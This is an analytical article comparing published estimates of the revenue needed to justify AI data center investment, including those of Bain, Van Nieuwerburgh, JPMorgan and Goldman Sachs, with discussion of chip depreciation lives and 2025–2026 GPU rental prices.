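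Spending may not reach $1.5 trillion through 14% growth, since forecasts for 2027 are already above $1 trillion. For Bain's figure to hold in 2031, spending would have to level off soon after 2027. If it rose to $1.2 trillion in 2027 and then slowly to $1.5 trillion, the required revenue would be about $3.4 trillion.

### Using a mature company's ratio during a buildout

A ratio of four is reasonable for a cloud company that has been running for decades, because its spending grows slowly and it still has to earn a return on buildings it paid for long ago. Suppose a company puts a third of its capital spending into buildings that last 20 years and the rest into equipment that lasts six. After 20 years of constant spending, it needs $3.40 of revenue for each dollar of capital spending, at a 50% margin and a 10% return. At a 43% margin, it needs $4. Six years after starting, it needs only about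 $2.30 at a 50% margin, because it has few old buildings to earn a return on.

The AI buildout is much closer to the young company. Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 is more than half of its revenue, which was running at about $258 billion a year in the third quarter. Meta mostly sells advertising, so it isn't a typical cloud provider, but that share is about twice Bain's 25%. Companies would have to return to Bain's level after the boom, and the revenue they would need depends heavily on the level chosen. Annual spending of $1.5 trillion requires $7.5 trillion of revenue at a ratio of 20%, $5 trillion at 30% and $3 trillion at 50%. 金融界 reported that Bain considers 25% ambitious but reasonable, given past trends at cloud providers.

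The $6 trillion could be about right, or even too low, because a cloud provider's ratio gives the revenue of cloud providers, while Bain's list of sources consists largely of what final customers would pay for subscriptions, robots or medicines. Those payments must also cover other expenses, such as a robotaxi company's cars or a drug company's clinical trials. If the companies selling AI products passed half of their revenue to cloud providers with a 50% margin, only 25 cents of each dollar that customers paid would be available to cover the data centers. At that 25% margin, with spending growing at 14%, the formula gives a ratio of four. Bain's total is therefore defensible as an estimate of what final customers must pay, though Bain derived it differently.

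The choice of ratio also affects what the shortfalls mean. Suppose, in the 2025 version, that spending is constant at $500 billion a year, assets last six years and the margin is 50%. Investors would then earn about 24% a year if the full $2 trillion of annual revenue arrived, far more than most require. They would still earn nearly 6% if only the $1.2 trillion that Bain could identify arrived. The $800 billion shortfall would therefore have reduced an extremely good return to a poor one without causing a loss. These returns assume that Bain's $500 billion is correct, but the cost per gigawatt suggests that it was too low.

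The 2026 shortfall is more serious. With 14% growth and the same margin, companies would need about $2.2 trillion of revenue in 2031 to get their money back, or $1.7 trillion if a third of the spending went into 20-year buildings. Bain's identifiable uses would bring in $1.2–1.8 trillion, so even with the more generous method, investors would roughly break even at the top of the range and lose money at the bottom. They would need some of the new markets to appear, but a 10% return would take $1–2 trillion of additional revenue, much less than $4.2 trillion.

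### Projecting demand without customers

Bain's calculation doesn't account for whether customers will decide to buy AI. Its 2025 projection relies on the trend in how much computing AI companies chose to put into their largest models. Investors' money let the companies do this whether or not customers had asked for the result. The growth in data center size, which Bain used in 2026, also measures what companies build, not whether customers will pay for it.

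Training is also likely to become the smaller use of computing. Bain expects inference, which means running finished models for users, to account for most AI computing by the end of the decade. In its *AI Data Center Forecast* (Bain, 2026), Bain wrote that inference was now "the center of gravity", partly because businesses were clearly finding uses for AI. Inference does depend on customers, so a forecast of it would have to start with how many people use AI, how much computing each task takes and what they pay.

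A separate Bain forecast, which combines different scenarios for the industry, is much lower than the training trend. Aigazine, a website about AI, reported the forecast's baseline as 163 gigawatts for all the world's data centers in 2030, with a range of 139 to 197, up from 67 in 2024. Even the top of that range, which covers all computing, is below the 200 gigawatts that Bain's technology report projected for AI alone.

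Still, people who doubted the trend in 2025 would have predicted spending less accurately than Bain. Bain noted in June 2026 that many had expected hyperscalers to pull back, but they instead spent considerably more. Companies may also be building so much because they can see orders that outsiders can't. Bain says power has become the main constraint on growth, which would be odd if the companies had no use for the capacity. Strong demand at today's prices is some evidence about 2027, but much weaker evidence about whether customers will pay trillions of dollars a year by 2031.

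Bain warned in 2025 that companies could end up with "catastrophic unutilized power and compute capacity" if they kept building and the trend slowed. Its ratio would be misleading in that situation. If disappointing sales led companies to cut a year's spending by $100 billion, required revenue would immediately fall by $400 billion under Bain's method. It would fall by only $46 billion under the general formula, because the companies would still have to pay for the chips they had already installed. If they stopped buying altogether, Bain's ratio would put required revenue at zero, even though they would still have trillions of dollars of equipment to pay off.

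## Estimates that start from a required rate of return

Van Nieuwerburgh, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs each started with a required return and calculated the revenue needed to produce it, whereas Bain used a ratio of revenue to capital spending that doesn't measure investors' returns. For a 10% return, Van Nieuwerburgh calculated $3.55 trillion a year and JPMorgan $650 billion a year. For a 15% return, Goldman Sachs calculated $1.42 trillion over three years. The choice of return explains little of the difference between these estimates, which comes mostly from how much investment they include, how long they assume it lasts and how much they assume a data center costs to run.

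### Van Nieuwerburgh: $3.55 trillion a year for American data centers

Van Nieuwerburgh bases his figure of $41 billion per gigawatt on five campuses of 200 megawatts. Each campus costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Most of the equipment cost at each campus is for about 1,170 racks of Nvidia chips at roughly $4 million each.

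He then estimates how much capacity companies will finish. Developers plan 509 gigawatts in the United States but will cancel or shrink many of those projects. In the September 2026 draft, 183 gigawatts are running by 2032 and another 118 open later. The required return is 10% unlevered, meaning 10% on the whole investment, regardless of how much is borrowed. At a 50% operating cash margin, the 183 gigawatts would need about $3.7 trillion of revenue a year, according to EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026). EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) reported on a revised version of the model from October.

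| | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, 2025–2032 | $10.3 trillion | nearly $9 trillion |
| US capacity added by 2032 | 183 gigawatts | 188 gigawatts |
| Annual required revenue | $3.725 trillion | $3.55 trillion |
| Required revenue per gigawatt | $20.4 billion | $18.9 billion |

Investment fell by about 13% and required revenue by only 5%. The September investment total included early spending on projects that would open after 2032, but the revenue figure excluded those projects because they would not be earning anything yet. The October version drops them from investment as well. Dividing $3.725 trillion by $10.3 trillion therefore understates what each dollar invested has to earn.

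Both revenue figures describe mature operation, when all the capacity is open and earning normally. Operators would also be replacing chips at that stage. About $6 trillion of the investment is equipment with a six-year life, so replacing it would cost about $1 trillion a year, even if no more data centers were built.

### Rebuilding the $3.55 trillion

The general formula, R = K × CRF(r, n) / m, comes close to this figure. Suppose that two thirds of $9 trillion goes into equipment that lasts six years and one third into buildings that last 30. At a 10% return and a 50% margin:

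(6 × 0.2296 + 3 × 0.1061) / 0.5 = $3.39 trillion

That is $160 billion too low. If buildings last 20 years, the answer is $3.46 trillion, and using the campus's exact equipment share of 68% brings it to $3.49 trillion. The remaining difference is less than 2% and may come from sites that opened in 2025, because companies paid for part of them before the period the $9 trillion covers.

Published variations on the model support a 20-year building life. For September, EconoTimes gave a range of $2.29 trillion to $6.72 trillion across different margins and returns, but didn't list the margins and returns it used. If buildings last 20 years, a 5% return with a 67% margin reproduces the low end, and a 15% return with a 33% margin reproduces the high end, both exactly. The same assumptions don't reproduce both ends if buildings last 30 years. For October, EconoTimes reported the effects of a one-third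 margin and of a three-year equipment life.

| Case | Published | Formula, 20-year buildings | Formula, 30-year buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, low end (5% return, 67% margin) | $2.29 trillion | $2.29 trillion | $2.27 trillion |
| September, high end (15% return, 33% margin) | $6.72 trillion | $6.72 trillion | $6.78 trillion |
| October, margin of about one third | $5.38 trillion | $5.38 trillion | $5.38 trillion |
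| October, three-year equipment life | $5.7 trillion | $5.71 trillion | $5.75 trillion |

The formula columns scale each month's central estimate up or down. The model apparently includes neither taxes on profit nor a year's delay before the first revenue, because either would have shifted the ends of the September range.

Starting from gigawatts instead of dollars gives a lower required revenue. At $41 billion each, 188 gigawatts cost $7.7 trillion and require $3.0 trillion of revenue a year. The model's $9 trillion works out to about $48 billion per gigawatt. In a Brookings podcast summarized in 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, Van Nieuwerburgh put the growth in campus costs at about 4% a year. At that rate, the cost per gigawatt would rise from $41 billion in 2025 to $48 billion in 2029, roughly the middle of the period. About half a trillion dollars of the required annual revenue therefore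 depends on a forecast of construction and chip prices.

That forecast may be too low. According to 张, in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元*, Nvidia expects its own revenue per gigawatt to rise from about $25 billion with its Blackwell chips to about $40 billion with its next-generation Rubin chips. Van Nieuwerburgh's model uses an equipment cost of about $33 billion per gigawatt. Raising that to $40 billion would bring the required revenue to about $4.1 trillion. But a gigawatt of Rubin chips should do more computing than a gigawatt of Blackwell chips, so its owner could have more to sell.

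### JPMorgan: $650 billion a year in perpetuity

In November 2025, JPMorgan estimated that about $5 trillion of AI investment through 2030 would need $650 billion of revenue a year, in perpetuity, to return 10%. That is 13 cents of annual revenue per dollar invested, a third of Van Nieuwerburgh's 39 cents for the same return.

Most of the gap comes from the "in perpetuity" assumption. If an asset never wears out, investors need only the annual return, not their original money back. A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year. Revenue of $650 billion would leave that much if running costs were no more than 23% of revenue.

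But chips wear out, and if 68% of the $5 trillion is equipment with a six-year life, replacing it costs about $570 billion a year. That would leave $80 billion of the $650 billion to pay for electricity and staff and to give investors their return. Even with no running costs, $650 billion would be too little, because $5 trillion of these assets must bring in $970 billion of cash a year to return 10%. Without those costs, $650 billion would be enough only if the assets lasted about 15 years on average.

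On Van Nieuwerburgh's assumptions, $5 trillion of investment needs about $1.9 trillion of revenue a year, roughly three times JPMorgan's figure of $650 billion. JPMorgan's figure is more plausible as the amount left after the owners have replaced their chips and paid most of their bills. That would make it closer to profit than to sales, so anomalyinvestments' comparison of it with $50–150 billion of current AI revenue is misleading and makes the shortfall look smaller than it is.

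The venture capitalist Tunguz, in *the 4 trillion dollar ai data center debt wave*, started from a similar $5 trillion of spending through 2030, citing JPMorgan's asset management arm among others. He concluded that AI revenue would have to grow from roughly $150 billion to $1.35 trillion, or 55% a year for five years. The $1.35 trillion is twice the revenue JPMorgan required for about the same spending.

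### Goldman Sachs: $1.42 trillion over three years

In September 2026, Eric Sheridan's team at Goldman Sachs made a narrower estimate of how much two years of spending by six companies would, on its own, have to bring in between 2028 and 2030. Goldman expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX to spend a total of about $1.73 trillion in 2026 and 2027.

赵, in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, set out the assumptions. A gigawatt costs $42 billion, so the money buys about 41 gigawatts. Chips, servers and networking take 70% of it and last five years, while land and buildings take 30% and last 15. Running costs are $836 million per gigawatt a year. The calculation then works upward from profit to revenue:

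| Step | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Profit after tax, at 15% of $863 billion | $129.5 billion |
| The same profit before tax | $164 billion |
| Depreciation of $1.21 trillion of equipment over five years | $242 billion |
| Depreciation of $518 billion of land and buildings over 15 years | $35 billion |
| Running costs of 41 gigawatts | $34 billion |
| Revenue (the last four rows added together) | about $475 billion |

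The $1.42 trillion is a three-year total, at $475 billion a year, but it is easy to misread as an annual figure next to JPMorgan's $650 billion or Bain's $6 trillion.

The 15% return is also somewhat less demanding than it looks, because Goldman applied it to average yearly spending of $863 billion, 张 reported, rather than to the full $1.73 trillion. The required profit is only 7.5% of the full amount. However, profit divided by original cost is a crude measure of return, because the companies also recover part of their investment each year through the revenue that covers depreciation. Using the general formula with Goldman's asset lives and the same revenue every year, the return is about 14% before tax and between 11% and 12% after tax. Requiring 15% of the full cost every year would raise the three-year total to $1.9 trillion, which corresponds to an after-tax return of more than 20%.

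Goldman's estimate requires only 27 cents of revenue a year per dollar invested, against Van Nieuwerburgh's 39, even though its hurdle rate is at least as high and its equipment wears out a year sooner, both of which should raise the required revenue. The estimate is lower because Goldman assumes lower running costs, at $836 million a year per gigawatt. A gigawatt used around the clock takes 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so this allows 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, staff and everything else. That is about 7% of the required revenue, which leaves an operating cash margin of 93%.

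Goldman's estimate of $475 billion would rise to about $880 billion with a 50% margin, and Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.55 trillion would fall to about $1.9 trillion with Goldman's running costs. The assumption about running costs separates the two estimates more than any other.

As with Bain's ratio, the right margin depends on whose revenue the calculation covers. A company that rents out racks of chips under long contracts might keep close to 90% of its revenue before depreciation, while 50% may be too high for one that sells AI products. Goldman's six companies do both, so the revenue they need probably lies between the amounts those two margins imply, though nobody can say where without knowing how they will divide their chips between customers and their own products.

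Goldman also varied the required return. The six companies would need $908 billion over the three years, or about $300 billion a year, to earn a zero return, and $1.89 trillion to earn 30%. The annual zero-return figure matches an estimate from Goldman analyst Ryan Hammond, who told clients that the largest AI infrastructure companies would need about $300 billion of annual AI revenue to break even, according to 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入* (2026).

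Goldman cited cloud orders as evidence that the revenue will come. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet had a combined backlog of $1.69 trillion in cloud contracts at the end of June 2026, up 152% in a year. By Goldman's method, the three companies need about $1 trillion of revenue between 2028 and 2030 to justify their share of the spending. That required revenue equals 59% of their combined backlog. For the individual companies, it equals 40% of Microsoft's backlog, 68% of Amazon's and 78% of Alphabet's.

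The comparison is encouraging, but it makes the companies' position look better than it is. The backlog includes commitments unrelated to cloud computing, and much of the rest comes from a few AI laboratories that must keep raising money to pay, as 赵 noted. The companies will also need equipment from before 2026 and after 2027 to fulfil these orders, so the $1.69 trillion must help pay for that too.

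The calculation's largest omission is the return on spending after 2027. Goldman expects the same six companies to spend another $4.14 trillion between 2028 and 2030. At 27 cents of annual revenue per dollar spent, their total spending from 2026 to 2030 would require about $1.6 trillion of revenue a year, more than three times the $475 billion. The calculation also leaves out about $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear on the companies' balance sheets, some of which will become rent payments.

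Goldman designed the exercise to answer investors who feared that returns might be negative. Goldman thinks the companies are almost certainly earning more than 15% on what they have already built. One reason, according to 金融界's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026), is that computing currently sells for well above the long-run price Goldman assumes.

### The estimates on one footing

On Van Nieuwerburgh's assumptions, with a 20-year life for buildings, each dollar invested needs about 39 cents of revenue a year. Equipment accounts for 31 cents and buildings for 7.5 cents. Applying this rate to every estimate removes the differences in method, so the results vary only with the amount invested.

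| Estimate | Published requirement | Investment it covers | Published annual revenue per dollar invested | Annual required revenue at 39 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn (Sequoia), July 2026 | $1.5 trillion over the chips' life | $750 billion, one year's spending | 33 cents, if spread over six years | $290 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, September 2026 | $1.42 trillion over three years | $1.73 trillion, two years' spending by six companies | 27 cents | $670 billion |
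| JPMorgan, November 2025 | $650 billion a year | about $5 trillion through 2030 | 13 cents | $1.9 trillion |
| Tunguz, September 2026 | $1.35 trillion a year | about $5 trillion through 2030 | 27 cents | $1.9 trillion |
| Bain, September 2026 | $6 trillion a year in 2031 | about $6.7 trillion, 2026–2031 | 90 cents | $2.6 trillion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October 2026 | $3.55 trillion a year | nearly $9 trillion in the US, 2025–2032 | 39 cents | $3.5 trillion |

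Bain didn't publish a figure for total investment, so the $6.7 trillion is an estimate that assumes spending grows at a constant annual rate from $780 billion in 2026 to $1.5 trillion in 2031. The investments in the rows overlap, so adding them together would count some spending twice.

Cahn's and Goldman's requirements are the smallest because they cover only one or two years of purchases. JPMorgan's published requirement is similar to Goldman's or slightly higher, but it covers almost three times as much investment. On the common basis, JPMorgan's requirement triples and Bain's falls by more than half. The other estimates agree fairly well that a dollar of investment needs to earn 27 to 39 cents a year, although Cahn's doesn't include any return on the investment.

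Replacing the 50% margin with Goldman's running costs would lower the last column by about 45%. The column would then show what data center owners need to collect. Customers of the finished AI products would have to pay considerably more than that.

The investment figures are forecasts, and they have been rising quickly. Analysts' consensus for the 2026 and 2027 capital spending of five hyperscalers rose by 66% in roughly the first nine months of 2026, from $1.14 trillion to $1.89 trillion. JPMorgan's $5 trillion now looks low, since Goldman Sachs expects its six companies alone to spend $5.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030. Such forecasts also don't necessarily contain any information about customers. A separate Goldman baseline, in which annual AI capital spending rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, starts from analysts' expectations of Nvidia's sales and does not try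 to predict adoption.

Stating the required revenue per gigawatt allows a comparison with what computing sells for. Goldman's six companies need $11.6 billion a year from each gigawatt, and Van Nieuwerburgh's data centers need $18.9 billion. According to 赵, Morgan Stanley assumes that renting out GPUs brings in about $22.9 billion per gigawatt and that selling access to AI models brings in about $30.4 billion. It estimates returns of 25% to 46% on these businesses. If Morgan Stanley's rental figure is right, rental revenue could fall by about half before Goldman's companies missed their target, but by only 17% before Van Nieuwerburgh's data centers missed theirs.

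The main question is therefore whether prices will hold up as capacity grows. The United States had about 50 gigawatts of data centers when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote his first draft in March 2026, and another 188 would nearly quintuple that. He accepts that "today's shortage can support attractive pricing", but points out that the shortage is no guide to prices once the data centers now under construction open. Goldman's target leaves much more room for prices to fall, partly because it includes so little for running costs and partly because the period it covers ends before most of the new capacity arrives.

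### Which return to require

The estimates use required rates of return from zero (Cahn) to 15% (Goldman), partly because lenders and shareholders expect different returns from the same data center.

Borrowing costs are the lowest required rates of return used in these estimates. Tunguz spread $431 billion of capital spending over five years, charged 5% interest and assumed a 60% margin, which gave required revenue of $180 billion a year. He charged interest on the full $431 billion every year, although the amount outstanding would fall as the company recovered its money. The capital recovery factor accounts for that decline and gives $166 billion a year.

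A lender's rate is too low for the project as a whole, because lenders get paid first and shareholders take the losses. The joint venture that owns Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana, for example, raised $27 billion of debt at 6.58% against assets of about $30 billion. If investors in the remaining $3 billion want 30% a year, the whole project has to return 0.9 × 6.58% + 0.1 × 30%, or 8.9%. A 30% return on equity and a 10% unlevered return can therefore describe nearly the same project, and applying the 30% to the entire cost would overstate the required return.

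Shareholders have reason to ask for such a high return. 许 noted that the owners of a project financed with 90% debt can lose everything if its cash flow falls by a tenth.

Even 8.9% is probably too low for chips. Hyperion's $30 billion pays for about two gigawatts, or $15 billion per gigawatt, which is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for buildings and power alone. Meta also promised to cover any shortfall if it leaves and the buildings sell for less than a guaranteed amount, so the lenders are relying on Meta's credit as well as on demand for AI. They still charged at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid to borrow directly. The hyperscalers mostly pay for the chips themselves, with shareholders' money. A required return of 10% or somewhat more is reasonable for a mixture of guaranteed buildings and unguaranteed chips.

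Companies may expect much higher returns than they require. Amazon told investors in mid-2026 that its servers and networking equipment break even in about three years and last five or six. If the cash comes in evenly, the return is about 20% a year with a five-year life and 24% with a six-year life.

As in the earlier $100 billion example, the exact rate matters much less for equipment than for buildings. This is the annual required revenue for $100 billion of investment at a 50% margin:

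| Required return | Equipment, six years | Buildings, 20 years | Van Nieuwerburgh's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $33 billion | $10 billion | $26 billion |
| 5% | $39 billion | $16 billion | $32 billion |
| 10% | $46 billion | $23 billion | $39 billion |
| 15% | $53 billion | $32 billion | $46 billion |
| 20% | $60 billion | $41 billion | $54 billion |

Raising the required return from 5% to 15% increases Van Nieuwerburgh's October estimate from $2.9 trillion to $4.2 trillion. Lowering the margin from 67% to 33% increases it from $2.6 trillion to $5.4 trillion, a change about twice as large.

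Whether the return is before or after tax also matters a little. Goldman's 15% is after tax, while Van Nieuwerburgh's 10% seems to ignore tax. If a company paid 21% tax on its profit and still wanted a 10% return, its chips would have to bring in about 7% more cash than if it paid no tax.

### When the revenue starts late

At a 10% required return, a one-year delay raises the revenue needed later by a tenth and a two-year delay by 21%, but only if the chips still have six full years of work ahead of them when they start. If better chips make them obsolete on the original date regardless, the delay also uses up part of their life. For $100 billion of chips, which would need $45.9 billion a year without a delay:

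| | One year late | Two years late |
|---|---|---|
| Chips still earn for six years | $50.5 billion | $55.6 billion |
| Chips become obsolete on the original date | $58.0 billion | $76.3 billion |

A two-year delay can therefore raise the required revenue by two thirds, more than an increase in the required return from 10% to 20% would. Delay is expensive when a company has received its chips but has no electricity to run them.

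Late buildings cost much less, because nobody needs to buy chips until the building is ready. The Hyperion venture borrowed its $27 billion in October 2025 for a site that Van Nieuwerburgh expects to start operating in 2029, and interest on the whole sum is about $1.8 billion a year. If only the buildings and power equipment wait an extra two years, the required revenue for Van Nieuwerburgh's mixture rises by about 4%.

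Customers can also arrive late. Goldman assumed the companies would use 60% of the new capacity in 2028, 80% in 2029 and 85% in 2030. If prices stay level and revenue is proportional to use, the $1.42 trillion splits into about $380 billion, $505 billion and $535 billion. A company that fell a year behind this schedule would have to make up the shortfall with higher prices or sales after 2030, when its oldest chips would be near the end of their five years.

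The wait could well be longer. SiliconANGLE (2025) projected nearly $4 trillion of cumulative capital spending and just under $2 trillion of cumulative AI revenue by 2030, and did not expect revenue to catch up until 2032. At a 50% margin, $2 trillion of revenue leaves $1 trillion of cash, about a quarter of what the companies would have spent. Chips bought in 2026 with a six-year life would also be due for replacement in 2032. Most of the money spent on them would be lost unless they kept generating revenue for more than six years.

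## How long the chips earn money

A chip bought in 2026 may still work and appear in its owner's accounts in 2032, after it has stopped earning money. Its physical life ends when it fails and isn't worth repairing. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads its cost. Its economic life ends when it no longer earns more than its power and upkeep cost. Required revenue depends on the economic life and rises as that life gets shorter. An equipment life of three years would raise Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate from $3.55 trillion to $5.7 trillion a year.

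Chips rarely stop earning money because they wear out. In November 2026, cloud companies still advertised GPUs released before 2020, at a median of $1.06 an hour, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. Those designs were nearly seven years old or older, though some of the machines may have been newer.

Electricity costs wouldn't quickly make a chip unprofitable to run either. Nvidia released the H100 in September 2022, and Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found cards on sale for $25,000–35,000 in July 2026. At the rate Appenzeller estimated, electricity for a $30,000 card costs about 10 cents an hour. In October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour. Staff, repairs and space add to the running costs, but the rental price could fall a long way before an owner would switch the chip off.

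A shortage of power can lead owners to retire chips sooner. In a data center with no spare electricity, an old chip uses power that a new one could use to earn more, so the owner may scrap the old chip while it still covers its costs. A shortage of new chips leads owners to keep old ones longer, because they have nothing to replace them with.

Brightman, of the investment firm Research Affiliates, applies a stricter test, according to Fortune (2026). He counts hardware as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers running costs, yearly depreciation and the cost of capital, and he thinks AI hardware reaches that point well before the end of the useful life used in the accounts. A chip that fails this test is a disappointing investment, but its owner has already paid for it and will keep renting it out as long as it brings in more cash than it costs to run.

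### What the accounts assume

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft lengthened the accounting lives of their servers from three or four years to six in the first half of the 2020s, according to theCUBE Research. Amazon has since partly reversed this, according to its filing in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta and Oracle have also made changes, according to Hudson Labs and the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet, respectively.

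| Company | Accounting life of servers | Latest change | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five or six years | Cut from six to five for some equipment, January 2025 | $0.7 billion less operating income in 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | Raised from four to five years, January 2025 | $2.92 billion less depreciation in 2025, adding $1.00 to earnings per share |
| Oracle | Six years | Raised from five, mid-2024 | – |
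| Alphabet | Six years | Raised from four, 2023 | – |
| Microsoft | Six years | Raised from four, 2023 | – |

CoreWeave, a cloud company that mostly rents out Nvidia chips, gave six years in the prospectus for its 2025 stock market listing.

Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its servers last in the same month that Meta lengthened its own, although Meta buys many of the same chips. Amazon cited "the increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI, and also retired some equipment early (Usvyatsky, 2025, *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings*). Each company's management knows its own equipment better than outsiders do, but choosing a longer life also raises the profit it reports.

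None of these changes moved any cash. Suppose that $100 billion of chips brings in $46 billion a year and costs $23 billion a year to run. With an accounting life of six years, the owner reports an annual profit of $6.3 billion before interest and tax. With five years the profit is $3 billion, and with three years it becomes a loss of $10.3 billion. In all three cases the owner has $23 billion of cash a year to repay investors. American tax law sets its own depreciation schedules, so even the tax bill stays the same. The revenue the chips must earn therefore doesn't change when a company changes their accounting life.

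Calculations that start from profit can obscure this. Goldman Sachs included $242 billion a year of equipment depreciation in its $475 billion of required revenue. Spreading the equipment's cost over six years instead of five would reduce the total by about $40 billion a year. The lower total would be right only if the chips earned money for the extra year.

### The case for short lives

In 2025 the short seller Michael Burry accused the big technology companies of inflating their profits by depreciating AI chips too slowly, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). If equipment makes up two thirds of the $800 billion that the five hyperscalers are spending in 2026, depreciating it adds about $90 billion a year to their expenses over six years, or $180 billion a year over three. If the companies assumed six years but the chips lasted only three, they would overstate their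 profit by about $90 billion a year on the 2026 purchases alone, and then have to write off the remaining half of the purchase price at once.

Burry's accusation depends on how long the chips earn money. The usual argument for a short life is that Nvidia often releases better chips. *GPU Depreciation*, an anonymous collection of evidence, dates the H100's generation to 2022, Blackwell to 2024–25 and Rubin to 2026–27. It argues that if chips have an economic life of two to three years, the accounts record only about half of the true depreciation. But older chips can keep earning money as long as customers can't get enough of the better ones.

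In his 2024 essay for Sequoia Capital, Cahn wrote that the market overestimated how well H100s bought that year would hold their value three to four years later, in 2027 and 2028. His reason was that the B100 would be 2.5 times as powerful. At that ratio, an H100 should rent for no more than 40% of the price of a B100 once customers can rent as many B100s as they like.

Harris Kupperman, the chief investment officer of Praetorian Capital, made the most pessimistic calculation. Wilkins's *There's a Stunning Financial Problem With AI Data Centers* reports his estimate that the AI data centers built in 2025 would have $40 billion of depreciation a year and only $15–20 billion of revenue. Revenue would have to rise tenfold for them to break even and reach $480 billion for them to earn a normal profit.

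Kupperman's figure of $40 billion in annual depreciation implies long asset lives. People nevertheless cite his calculation as one about short-lived chips, and he did stress that chips become obsolete within a few years. Wilkins gives data center spending in 2025 as $375 billion, which would take more than nine years to write off at $40 billion a year. Annual depreciation would be about $48 billion if equipment were written off over six years and buildings over 20, or $90 billion if equipment were written off over three.

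Kupperman's pessimism comes from a low margin before depreciation. Revenue of $15–20 billion would need to only double or triple to equal $40 billion of depreciation. It would need to rise tenfold, to $150–200 billion, if running costs take around three quarters of revenue. At a 25% margin, $480 billion of revenue leaves $120 billion of cash, or $80 billion of profit after depreciation, which is 21% of the amount spent. On Van Nieuwerburgh's assumptions of a 50% margin and a 10% return, the same spending requires about $146 billion of revenue a year. Kupperman could be right about the margin, but his result is weak evidence about how long chips last.

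### Rents during the shortage

Anyone who expected the H100 to be nearly worthless by now was wrong. Its rent has risen for most of the past year:

| Date | H100 rent per hour | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Cloud rents (Ornn) |
| Early September 2026 | $3.28 | Cloud rents (Ornn) |
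| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Transactions at smaller AI clouds |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median of advertised prices |

These figures measure different things and don't form one series. The two October figures, from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), differ by almost 30% for the same chip in the same week. But rental prices clearly rose over the year, by nearly 60% according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026).

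The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 companies that rent computing power or rent it out. According to its report *The Great GPU Shortage*, most of them had expected H100 rents to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. Instead, AI agents and open models used far more computing than before, and soaring memory prices made servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. By the spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

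Customers who couldn't get new chips kept their old ones. Some renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some signed for four more years. These renewals are better evidence of a long life than hourly prices, because a customer who commits for years expects to have a use for the chip. (SemiAnalysis sells data to investors in this market and helps to arrange rentals, so it does well when people take GPUs seriously as an asset.)

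Older chips such as the H100 can still run finished models for users, train small and medium-sized models, or adapt existing models to particular tasks. SiliconANGLE argued in late 2025 that moving chips from demanding training to this kind of work would keep them in use longer, as Amazon had done with ordinary servers. But SiliconANGLE still expected Nvidia's faster releases to shorten the period over which companies depreciate the chips from six years to five.

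Yet the H100's rent has fallen relative to that of newer chips roughly as Cahn expected. In September it rented for 49% as much as a B200, a chip closely related to the B100, compared with the 40% or so that his performance figures imply. Its rent rose because the rents of newer chips did, and those depend on the shortage. In July, a GB300, one of the newest Blackwell chips, rented for $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract but only about $4.00 on a six-year contract, according to Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*. If new chips rented for $4.00 an hour and the H100 for 40–49% of that, the H100 would earn $1.60–1.96 an hour. That is roughly its rent in October 2025, before the shortage became severe, and still many times the cost of its electricity.

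Purchase prices also give some indication of future earnings, although Nishball and colleagues note that lenders still lack a good reference for the value of used GPUs. At the August rent of $2.69 an hour, an H100 in constant use brings in about $23,600 a year. If running costs take half of that, the card would need two to three years to earn back the $25,000–35,000 that sellers were asking, excluding the cost of its server. Anyone who pays that much must expect the H100 to earn money until at least 2028 or 2029. However, these are asking prices, and the cards may be new.

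In November 2026 the chip rental market cooled. Parekh (2026) reported in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, the chip that followed the H100. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants for about $5 an hour, below the going rate of $6.53. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply", and brokers told the publication that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they didn't need.

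It is too early to call this the end of the shortage. Even the discounted $5 is more than the $4.56 that an H200 cost in September. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reports that companies that track rents blamed a one-time dip on new American rules that stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centers. In early December a B200 rented for $8.92 on Ornn's measure, up 40% in three months, and for $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's, up 20%. *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (中财网, 2026) reports that a cloud company recovers the cost of the chip in about nine months at such rents.

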